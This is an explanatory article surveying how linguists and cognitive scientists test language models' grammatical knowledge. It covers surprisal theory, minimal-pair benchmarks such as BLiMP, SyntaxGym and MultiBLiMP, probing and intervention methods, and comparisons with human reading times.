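# Testing what language models represent with tools from linguistics and cognitive science

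## Background: language models, grammatical contrasts and surprisal

"The author near the senators is good" is grammatical, but "The author near the senators are good" is not, because the verb must agree in number with its subject, "author", rather than with the closer noun, "senators". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) use this contrast in *CausalGym*, a set of tests for language models, the kind of system that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that correctly gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators" may be tracking which noun is the subject. Or it may be following a simpler rule, such as agreement with the first noun in the sentence, which works here but fails in "Near the senators, the author is waiting".

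Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have relied on contrasts like this for decades. They cannot directly observe how a reader processes a sentence, so they infer it from judgments, errors and reading times. Since about 2016, researchers have tested neural networks on the same sorts of sentences. With networks, they can also record the internal states and change them in the middle of a sentence.

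### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the textbook's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Training repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the word that actually came next, without anyone supplying rules of grammar. To produce text, the model picks a word from the distribution, appends it and predicts again.

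Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, which makes it easy to compare "is" with "are". Tokenizers split words in other languages into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

The simplest language models, such as n-gram models, do not use neural networks. An n-gram model counts how often sequences of n words occur in a corpus and predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 3, the model predicts the verb in the opening example from "the senators" alone, and the counts will probably favour "are". N-gram models remain useful as baselines because a grammar test that one of them can pass does not require much knowledge of grammar.

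Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A model may have from 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, an earlier draft of the same book). Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which the textbook calls a feedforward layer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each earlier token by comparing it with the current one, then adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. The MLP block works on each position separately. In the opening example, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "senators", so information about "author" can reach that vector only through attention.

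Heads and MLP blocks add their output to the vector they read. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation. Arora and colleagues point out that the residual stream is a bottleneck because it is the only path from one layer to the next, so anything in the input that affects the output must be present at some token position in every layer. If the singular number of "author" influences the verb, it is somewhere in the activations at every layer, where a researcher can look for it.

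Much of the early work used an older design, the recurrent network, and in particular the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward, so it can use information about the subject later only if the hidden state preserves that information through each intervening word.

### Surprisal

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context:

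$$S(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})$$

With base 2 the unit is the bit. A word of probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. A word of probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and a word that is certain to come has none. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so surprisals add: if a model splits a word into two tokens with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2, the word comes to 2 + 1 = 3 bits. (There is a wrinkle, which *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) works out. Many models mark a word boundary only at the start of the next token, so the calculation also has to include the probability that the word ends there.)

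Psycholinguists studied predictability long before neural language models existed. In a cloze test (Taylor, 1953), people complete a fragment such as "He mailed the letter without a", and the share who write "stamp" estimates the word's probability. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) reviews later findings that readers spend less time on predictable words and skip them more often, and that the N400, an electrical brain response, differs between expected and unexpected words.

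Hale (2001) turned this into a word-by-word theory of reading difficulty in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, which won an ACL Test of Time Award in 2026. Hale assigned a probability to each rule of a small hand-built grammar and used a parser to compute, at every word, the total probability of all the analyses still compatible with the sentence so far. On "The horse raced past the barn fell", a sentence that confuses most readers, surprisal stays at 1 bit or less through "barn" and then jumps to about 5.9 bits at "fell". At that word, "raced" can no longer be the main verb, and the reader has to take "raced past the barn" as a description of the horse.

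Levy explains the logarithm in surprisal by modelling a reader who assigns probabilities to all the structures a sentence might turn out to have. Each new word rules out some structures, and the reader scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one again. If the remaining structures held 1/8 of the total probability before the word, each becomes eight times as probable. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the size of this update as log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which equals the word's surprisal. The theory therefore predicts that raising a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 eases reading as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

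On this account, sentence structure affects reading difficulty only through word probabilities, so two different grammars that assign the same probabilities make the same predictions about reading. Psycholinguists found this convenient because they could test the theory without first settling on the correct grammar. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains that this is also why surprisal from a model trained only on strings of words can stand in for a reader's changing beliefs about structure. The same property makes it hard to tell from surprisal what a system represents, because very different internal workings can produce identical surprisals.

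### Minimal pairs

Raw surprisal does not measure grammaticality. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer. GPT-2 assigns the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ (a surprisal of about 49 bits) and the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵ (about 55 bits). The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

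The remedy is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can be paired with the same sentence using "is" instead of "are". Everything before the verb is identical, so topic, plausibility and length don't affect the comparison. The verbs still differ in frequency, so experimenters combine singular and plural subjects with both verb forms, which gives four sentences per item. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as a success only if the model prefers the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, so a model that always prefers "is" fails.

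The result depends on how one compares the four sentences. In the GPT-2 data that Futrell and Mahowald plot, when the two verbs are compared in the same context, the correct verb is more probable every time after plural subjects, but only 79% of the time after singular ones. (People get 85% on this task.) Comparing the same verb across two contexts cancels out the verb's own frequency, and the verb is then more probable in the grammatical context in all cases for "is" and in 95% for "are". Testing a model's grammar by comparing probabilities within minimal pairs is called targeted syntactic evaluation, and large collections of pairs for it include BLiMP and SyntaxGym.

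### Agreement, filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity

Subject-verb agreement is the most studied case. *Under the Hood* (2018) breaks the task into detecting the number of the subject, storing it across the words that follow, and matching the right noun to the right verb. The noun between the subject and the verb is called a distractor, or in many papers an attractor. In the opening example, an n-gram model with n below 5 has no access to "author" when it predicts the verb, and the words it does have access to favor the wrong verb form. An experimenter can put the subject out of range of larger n-gram models by adding words before the verb.

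People also make agreement errors. Bock and Miller found in 1991 that speakers given "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are", and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) starts from that result. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement in humans*, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023) varied the distance between the distractor and the verb while keeping sentence length constant. Both people and two neural networks made more mistakes when the distractor was close to the verb, but the networks' accuracy fell almost to chance while people remained mostly accurate. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that such drops may point to surface heuristics in the models rather than a general agreement rule. That may be right, but the human errors weaken the inference, since few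 people would conclude from "the key to the cabinets are" that English speakers have no agreement rule.

A filler-gap dependency links a fronted phrase to the empty position where a listener interprets it. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" is the filler, and the gap is the spot after "devoured" where the object would normally stand. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, build each item in four versions:

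- (a) I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise.
- (b) I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. (ungrammatical)
- (c) I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. (ungrammatical)
- (d) I know what the lion devoured at sunrise.

If a model has learned the dependency, "what" should raise surprisal when the object is present and lower it when the object is missing. The measure is (S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c)). If "what" adds 2 bits in the first comparison and removes 3 in the second, the result is 2 − (−3) = 5 bits. This is hard for a model that only counts neighbouring words, because a gap has no token to count and the word that permits it may be far away. In the experiments of Wilcox and colleagues, a 5-gram model scored exactly zero. Once the filler is out of range, the model assigns the same probabilities after "what" as after "that", so both differences are zero. Two LSTMs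 had clearly positive scores, and 8 to 12 extra words between filler and gap did not consistently lower them. Linguists call the places where a gap cannot occur islands, such as the "after" clause in the ungrammatical "I know what the lion slept after it devoured".

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words such as "any", "ever" and "anymore" that need a licensing context, typically negation. "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but for most speakers "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Questions and conditionals also license some NPIs ("If she ever drinks milk again..."). The negative word must be in the right structural position, so it is not enough for a model to learn that "ever" tends to follow "no" or "not". *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) states the rule in terms of scope, roughly the part of the sentence that the negation applies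 to. "No bill that the senator likes has ever found support" is grammatical. "The bill that no senator likes has ever found support" is not, although its "no" is nearer to "ever". *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) found this error in two LSTMs, for which a "no" inside the relative clause lowered the surprisal of a later "ever" or "any".

Contrasts are also harder when the words involved are far apart. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a collection of minimal pairs for negative polarity items (NPIs) in 33 languages, gives the example "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk", where "ever" depends on "no". On the English pairs, twelve current multilingual models average 98.5% and a 5-gram model gets 62.3%, where guessing would give 50%. On the Finnish pairs, though, the 5-gram model reaches 89.5%, because a window of a few words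 is enough for most of the items. A high score on the Finnish pairs is therefore little evidence that a model represents sentence structure.

### Behaving, encoding and using

A model that passes all these tests behaves as if it knew the rules. It takes separate evidence to show that its activations contain the information the rules refer to, and further evidence to show that the model uses this information to choose the verb.

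Sentence probabilities are evidence about a model's behaviour. Such evidence is useful, since linguists have always inferred speakers' knowledge of grammar from their judgments, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that the same procedure applies to networks. Carefully designed training data can make the evidence stronger. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained models on English-like text in which subject and verb were always adjacent. That text fits the rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" equally well. The models nevertheless preferred "The key to the cabinets is", which they cannot have memorised. However, *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cautions that surprisal may not directly reflect a model's internal representations, and Levy's point about grammars with identical word probabilities gives a general reason why.

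To test what a model encodes, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property, such as the subject's number, from activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. But this doesn't show that any later layer uses it. In the opening example, the activations very likely also encode the number of "senators", which should not affect the verb. A model can also produce the wrong verb even when a probe correctly predicts the subject's number.

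Interventions provide evidence about whether a model uses the information it represents. A researcher runs the model on "The author near the senators", replaces part of an activation with what the model computed for "The authors near the senators", and checks whether "are" becomes more probable than "is". If it does, the replaced part had a causal effect on the verb. Many of these experiments rely on causal abstraction, a framework that uses such replacements to test an explicit hypothesis about how the model works. When they introduced CausalGym, Arora and colleagues complained that psycholinguists had extensive sets of test sentences but neglected mechanisms, while interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, tested their methods on one-off datasets. The two fields need each other, because what an intervention can show depends on the sentences used. In "The author near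 the senators", the subject is also the first noun, so the replacement would also change the verb in a network that simply makes the verb agree with the first noun.

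## Testing grammar with sentence probabilities

In 2016 Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg took sentences from Wikipedia, switched the verb between singular and plural, and checked whether a neural network gave the original verb a higher probability than the changed one. The networks of the time did poorly when the subject was far from the verb or separated from it by other nouns. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) traces targeted syntactic evaluation back to this experiment.

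A network could get many such sentences right from word associations alone, because words like "dogs" and "bark" often occur together. Gulordava and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by taking sentences in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian and replacing the content words with others of the same part of speech. The resulting sentences were grammatical but nonsensical, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The networks still mostly chose the right form, which word associations don't explain well. In the same year, Marvin and Linzen generated their sentences from a small hand-written grammar so they could control exactly how much text separated the subject and verb.

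In 2019, Futrell and colleagues moved closer to psycholinguistics by treating the network as the subject of an experiment and measuring its surprisal at each word. For example, a reader expects a second clause after "When the farmer left", so a full stop should be more surprising there than after "The farmer left".

### How SyntaxGym scores an item

SyntaxGym, which Gauthier, Hu and colleagues released in 2020, puts experiments of this kind into a common format. Each test suite covers one construction and contains multiple items. An item is one sentence in several versions, called conditions, all divided into the same regions. The designer states predictions as inequalities between the surprisals of particular regions. A model passes an item if all the inequalities hold, and its score on the suite is the share of items it passes. CausalGym later reused SyntaxGym's sentences.

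In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an example agreement item that combines the subjects "The farmer near the clerks" and "The farmers near the clerk" with the verbs "knows" and "know". For each subject, one inequality compares the two verbs.

The filler-gap item about the lion and the gazelle also has four conditions, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. Here it is with invented surprisals, in bits:

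| Condition | Beginning | "a gazelle" | "at sunrise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler, no gap | I know that the lion devoured | 9 | 8 |
| Filler, no gap | I know what the lion devoured | 12 | 8 |
| No filler, gap | I know that the lion devoured | (absent) | 14 |
| Filler, gap | I know what the lion devoured | (absent) | 8 |

This model passes because it satisfies both inequalities. The object should be more surprising after "what" than after "that", and it is (12 versus 9). In the sentences without an object, "at sunrise" should be less surprising after "what", which also holds (8 versus 14).

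A second model might give "a gazelle" 9 bits in both conditions. It has learned that a missing object requires a filler, but not that a filler requires a gap. It fails the item because it assigns "a gazelle" the same probability in "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" as in the version without a filler. On the combined measure that Wilcox and colleagues used, it would still score well, with 0 − (8 − 14) = 6 bits against 9 for the first model. Testing the inequalities separately shows which half of the dependency a model hasn't learned.

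### How BLiMP scores a sentence

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is simpler and much larger. Warstadt and colleagues published it in 2020 with 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, generated from templates and an annotated vocabulary. The paradigms cover 12 phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, irregular verb forms, island effects, quantifiers and ellipsis (listed in *RuBLiMP*, a Russian counterpart from 2024). One pair contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself".

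The model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher log probability to the whole grammatical sentence than to the whole ungrammatical one, with no separate scores for regions. Jumelet and colleagues point out that this measure has the advantage of working whether the verb comes before or after its subject. The disadvantage is that every difference between the two sentences affects the result. For example, "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" could be paired with the same sentence using "that" instead of "what". If the log probability of "that" straight after "I know" is 4 bits higher than that of "what", the model gets the pair right only if the missing object makes the rest of the sentence more than 4 bits less likely after "that" than after "what".

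Templates also produce some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", and people don't always agree with the labels. Warstadt and colleagues collected 20 judgments on each of five pairs per paradigm. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, a majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of these pairs, but individual raters agreed in only 88.6% of their judgments. The 88.6% figure is the natural one to compare with a model's score.

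*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared three large language models with human checkers and found that the models caught few of the pairs that people reject. The pairs they did flag tended to be ones that language models get wrong, so removing those pairs from a benchmark will probably inflate the scores of the models it tests.

### What models score

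Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles, up to the end of July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of transformers and extracted 3,074 datapoints. They found English BLiMP scores in 25 papers, 11 of which gave results by phenomenon. All but 8 of these 368 results are above the baseline. The median score is over 85% for every kind of agreement. The median is below 75% for binding (which nouns a word like "herself" can refer to), argument structure (which verbs take an object, for instance), NPI licensing, control and raising, quantifiers, and islands. Graichen and colleagues describe most of the phenomena below 75% as lying between syntax and meaning.

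Ellipsis is an exception, since several models match or beat people on it. But BLiMP tests only a narrow kind of ellipsis whose violations may be easy to spot. Models that do well on one phenomenon usually do well on the others, which Graichen and colleagues take as a sign of a general syntactic ability.

The average in the review is 72%, but that figure pools models of very different sizes and ages. About 30% of the datapoints come from BERT, a 2018 Google model, and 58% come from BERT and its variants together. BERT is bidirectional (it predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides), so its results may not apply to chatbots. Most of the articles (69%) tested only English.

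Newer models do somewhat better, though less than one might expect. The test requires the probability of every token in a given sentence, which companies generally don't disclose for their strongest models, so recent scores come from open-weight ones. Wang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They divided each sentence's log probability by its length, and the models scored between 75% and 80% on BLiMP.

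Making large models even larger doesn't seem to help much. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) regenerated all 67 paradigms with new vocabulary. On common words, Llama 3.1 scored 75.7% with 8 billion parameters and 75.9% with 70 billion, while the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 78.6%. Graichen and colleagues found that larger models score higher across the literature as a whole, but most of that gain may come from increasing the size of small models.

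Models that almost always write fluent English thus score about ten points below individual human raters. Either they lack some grammatical knowledge that fluent writing doesn't require, or they have it and comparing probabilities doesn't reveal it. The disputes below are largely about which explanation is right.

### Other languages

Researchers have built counterparts to BLiMP for Chinese, Japanese, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and other languages. Some translated and adapted the English templates, some collected examples from linguistics journals, and some altered sentences from annotated corpora. MultiBLiMP, by Jumelet and colleagues, covers 101 languages. Its 128,321 pairs all test agreement between a subject and a verb or participle.

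Nobody could write that many pairs by hand, so Jumelet and colleagues automated the work. Their program finds a subject and its verb in an annotated sentence, looks up another form of the verb in a morphological database, and swaps it in. The danger is that the new sentence may be perfectly good. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and when the subject comes first the verb is plural only 16% of the time in the annotated text. A model that preferred the singular would be right, and the test would mark it wrong. The program therefore first counts how often subject and verb match in each language and discards the cases where agreement is clearly optional. (In Dutch they match about 99% of the time.)

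Of the 42 models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion did best, both scoring 90.2%. Llama scored 97.8% on the 10% of languages most common on the web and 81.1% on the least common 60%. The large models seem to get too little of the rarer languages in their training mix, so the drop need not mean that those languages have harder grammar. The Goldfish models, which have about 125 million parameters and are each trained on at most a gigabyte of text in a single language, were significantly better than every other model in 14 languages. Llama was significantly better than all the others in 2 languages, and Gemma in 3.

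Some other factors are less intuitive. Models with the additional training that turns them into chatbots scored about 3 points lower than the versions without it. Models were more often wrong when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one, which has nothing to do with grammar. Nouns between the subject and verb that differed in number from the subject lowered scores, as in 2016, but distance alone did not.

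Graichen and colleagues analyzed 1,557 accuracy scores from 113 languages. They sorted the languages by how much digital text and software exists for them, and accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale. This confirmation is only partly independent, because 77% of their datapoints on agreement come from MultiBLiMP.

High scores on agreement are also weak evidence that a model can handle other constructions. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" and notes that models in an earlier benchmark scored as low as 17% on some long-range dependencies in Japanese. Guessing would score about 50%, so something in the sentences was leading the models to prefer the wrong answer. Güven and colleagues compared six models on MultiBLiMP and on their own pairs for negative polarity items, in the 28 languages that both cover. The models averaged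 94.4% on agreement and 89.7% on polarity items, but the strongest models did almost equally well on both.

### Can a model pass without grammar?

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that many of these tests are too easy to support the conclusions people want to draw from them. BLiMP has six paradigms for subject-verb agreement. In four of them, the subject is next to the verb, so a model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words could pass. The other two put a distractor between the subject and the verb, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass all six by making the verb agree with the first noun.

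They then wrote a simple rule of this sort for every paradigm, each of which ignored sentence structure. The rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP and were perfect on 14 of its 67 paradigms. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, the rules reached 93.97%. One of Zorro's island paradigms can be solved with the rule "choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*".

So a list of crude rules beats all the recent open models in the previous section on roughly the same test. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues looked at each paradigm before writing its rule and knew which rule to apply to each pair. A language model has to handle all 67,000 pairs with no hint about what is being tested. They don't claim that models work by such rules, only that a model could get a high BLiMP score either by knowing grammar or by knowing a large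 number of tricks.

For a more competitive second baseline, they trained 5-gram models on speech to and around children, the same text used to train a small transformer called BabyBERTa. One 5-gram model used words and another used parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on about a third of the BLiMP paradigms.

One remedy is to run an n-gram model on every pair and score the language models separately on the pairs it gets wrong. Güven and colleagues did this for polarity items. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that a 5-gram model gets right and 87.7% on the pairs it gets wrong. The difference was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.8 for the largest. Sequences of up to five words can't explain the 87.7%, because the 5-gram model relies on those sequences and fails on these pairs. The method doesn't rule out longer-range shortcuts, such as making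 a verb agree with the first noun.

Models might also do well on these tests by remembering common phrases. White and Arase tested this by generating each paradigm in three versions, with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives. One sentence with very rare words is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman", and its ungrammatical partner replaces "lugged" with "lolled". As expected, the rare words made the sentences much less probable. But accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with very rare words than with common ones, depending on the model.

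Accuracy fell on sentences that depend on facts about a particular word, for instance that "loll" takes no object or that a "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) is female. An English speaker who had never met these words would have the same trouble. Accuracy did not fall on morphology, which includes agreement. One would expect this pattern from a model with a general rule for agreement and gaps in its vocabulary, and it is hard to explain by memorised phrases.

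Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a different dataset, LI-Adger, which contains sentences from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight hand-made versions of each sentence type. After they corrected for word frequency, a trigram model did about as well on this dataset as the BabyBERTa models. The neural models' ratings also varied more across the eight versions than human ratings did (0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for humans).

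In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of test underrates models because the sentences in a pair can differ too much in meaning. A related collection from the same journal pairs a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". It's unclear how much of the LI-Adger result such differences explain, since Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for vocabulary.

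### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, as linguists ask native speakers. They reported that the models were often wrong, answered inconsistently and tended to say yes. Hu and Levy argued the same year that prompting is no substitute for measuring probabilities. In 2024, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied to Dentella's group by comparing sentence probabilities instead, and found that the models agreed with human judgments.

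The argument for using sentence probabilities is that answering "Is this sentence grammatical?" takes more than knowing grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned every rule of English and still be unable to answer. Small children can also know grammar without being able to answer, and linguists don't test them by asking for grammaticality judgments.

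Leivada, Günther and Dentella respond that this applies different standards to people and machines. A person can look at a single sentence and say that something is wrong with it. They argue that if a model needs the correct version for comparison, it already differs from human speakers. Hu and colleagues answer that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube, and that a fair test has to suit the test taker.

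White and Arase tested the smaller Gemma 4 model with both methods on the same sentence pairs and got very different results. On common words, the model scored 78.3% when they compared sentence probabilities, but 56.4% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". On very rare words, the second score fell to 49.4%, no better than chance. Someone who used only the second method would have wrongly concluded that the model knows almost no English grammar.

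Prompted answers are also affected by things that should not matter. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes experiments in which models' judgments about the same sentences depended heavily on whether the question was in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian or Korean.

But the question isn't settled in favour of probabilities. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which prompting outperformed direct probability comparison for larger models. That makes sense if smaller models had trouble with answering questions rather than with grammar, since larger models are better at answering questions. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a rule. When a large model answers correctly, that is decent evidence that it has some access to the rule, though perhaps through the grammar books in its training data.

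### Can probability stand for grammaticality?

Leivada's group also argues, more fundamentally, that if probability tracked grammaticality, all grammatical sentences would be above some probability threshold and all ungrammatical ones below it. There is no such threshold, as the example of the snails and the ancient crustaceans suggests.

Hu and colleagues reply with a small model of where text comes from. A writer first has a message *m*, with some probability P(m), and then puts it into words. Usually the result is grammatical, but with a small probability ε the writer makes an error. The grammatical sentence *s* for this message then has a probability of about

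$$P(s) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m) \approx P(m)$$

and a version *s′* with one error has

$$P(s') \approx \varepsilon \cdot A \cdot P(m)$$

where A is a roughly constant factor that depends on how many different errors are possible and on how probable the neighbouring messages are. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx -\log(\varepsilon A)$$

The message has dropped out, and what remains is the cost of the error.

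Suppose εA is about 1/1,000, or 2⁻¹⁰. A common message might have a probability of 2⁻³⁰ when expressed grammatically, so its ungrammatical version has 2⁻⁴⁰. A rare message might have a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ even when expressed grammatically. The ungrammatical sentence for the common message is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the grammatical sentence for the rare one. In both minimal pairs the grammatical sentence is more probable than the ungrammatical one, but no single threshold could separate all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. On this account, we should expect no such threshold in any system that has learned both grammar and what people tend to talk about.

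The derivation also shows when a minimal pair will mislead. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. The first is one letter away from "The moon emerges", and people talk about one moon much more often than about several. The two sentences therefore convey different messages, and the first message is so much more probable that its sentence gets a higher probability despite the error.

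Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend mainly on the message. Differences in log probability within pairs also correlated with differences in human ratings. As predicted, this second correlation was weaker in English when the two sentences differed more in meaning, but it did not clearly weaken in Chinese.

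They then pooled the English sentences and computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The AUC was never above 0.75, even after several corrections for length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right.

This answers the objection about thresholds well, but it doesn't remove the contrast with people, who can judge one sentence at a time. The linguist Katzir has written that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, and sentence probabilities can't refute that because they mix the two by construction.

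Wang and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal activations. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and novels and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. Then they trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using only the activations at the last token. The training data included no linguists' examples. They tested the probe on BLiMP, on SyntaxGym and on CoLA, a collection of single sentences with acceptability labels.

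On pooled BLiMP sentences the probe's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the model, against roughly 0.6 for probability. On minimal pairs it also did better overall, with 80% to 88%. For the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the accuracies on minimal pairs break down as follows:

| Phenomenon | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 99% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 83% | 95% |
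| Ellipsis | 82% | 74% |
| NPI licensing | 71% | 91% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 67% | 83% |
| Argument structure | 65% | 85% |
| Island effects | 65% | 78% |

The largest gains are mostly on the constructions where comparing sentence probabilities works worst. This suggests that at least some of the low BLiMP scores come from the method, and that the models have more information about these constructions than those scores show.

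The probe was clearly worse than sentence probability at spotting implausible sentences, such as "The actor won the battle" next to "The actor won the award". This suggests that it has not merely learned to notice scrambled or strange text. The probe also transferred to languages it had not been trained on. With the same Gemma model, its AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, against 0.66 for probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability remained slightly ahead.

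An AUC of 0.79 is still far from a speaker's ability to judge single sentences, and "entirely foreign" looks too strong but not completely wrong. There is also some reason to doubt that the models use this information when they predict the next word. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that how well probes recover syntax from a model does not predict the model's score on tests like BLiMP.

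## Comparing model surprisal with human reading

Reading times allow a closer comparison between models and people than grammaticality judgments do, because they can be measured for every word. Surprisal theory, which goes back to Hale and Levy, predicts these times. In its usual form, it holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so each extra bit should add the same number of milliseconds, whether surprisal goes from 2 bits to 3 or from 12 to 13.

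The relevant surprisal depends on the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe directly. Cloze tests can estimate the probability of common continuations but not of unlikely ones. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* points out that, on a logarithmic scale, going from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0099 is as big a step as going from 0.01 to 0.99. With 100 participants, a word with probability 0.0001 would almost never come up and one with probability 0.0099 would come up about once, so a cloze test can hardly tell them apart. A language model assigns a probability to any word, however unlikely, so researchers use the model's expectations in place of the reader's. Every test of the theory therefore also tests how well the model's expectations match the reader's.

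### How the test works

In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. In eye tracking, they see the whole text while a camera records where their eyes rest. A common measure is gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time. With both methods, a difficult word often slows reading of the next word too, an effect called spillover.

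Long words and rare words take longer to read, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore fit two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline uses only properties such as length and frequency, and the second regression adds surprisal:

$$\text{RT}(w_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{length}(w_t) + \beta_2\,\text{frequency}(w_t) + \beta_3\,S(w_t) + \dots$$

The dots stand for the same properties of the preceding words, which account for spillover. The coefficient β₃ is the slowdown in milliseconds per bit. To see how much surprisal helps, researchers compare the probability density *f* that each regression gives to the reading times people actually produced, preferably on data they did not use for fitting:

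$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\log f_{\text{with surprisal}}(\text{RT}_t) - \log f_{\text{baseline}}(\text{RT}_t)\right]$$

If Δ is zero, adding surprisal to word length and frequency does not improve the prediction of reading times. If Δ is 0.03 (with natural logarithms), adding surprisal makes the observed reading time for an average word about 3% more probable.

### Milliseconds per bit

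In 2013, Smith and Levy used English eye-tracking data and an n-gram model to estimate that reading slows by 3.75 ms per bit of surprisal. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, tested the relationship between surprisal and reading time in languages from five families, including Korean, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read 12 short encyclopedia-style articles with the same content in every language. Surprisal computed with the multilingual model mGPT improved the prediction of gaze duration in all eleven languages.

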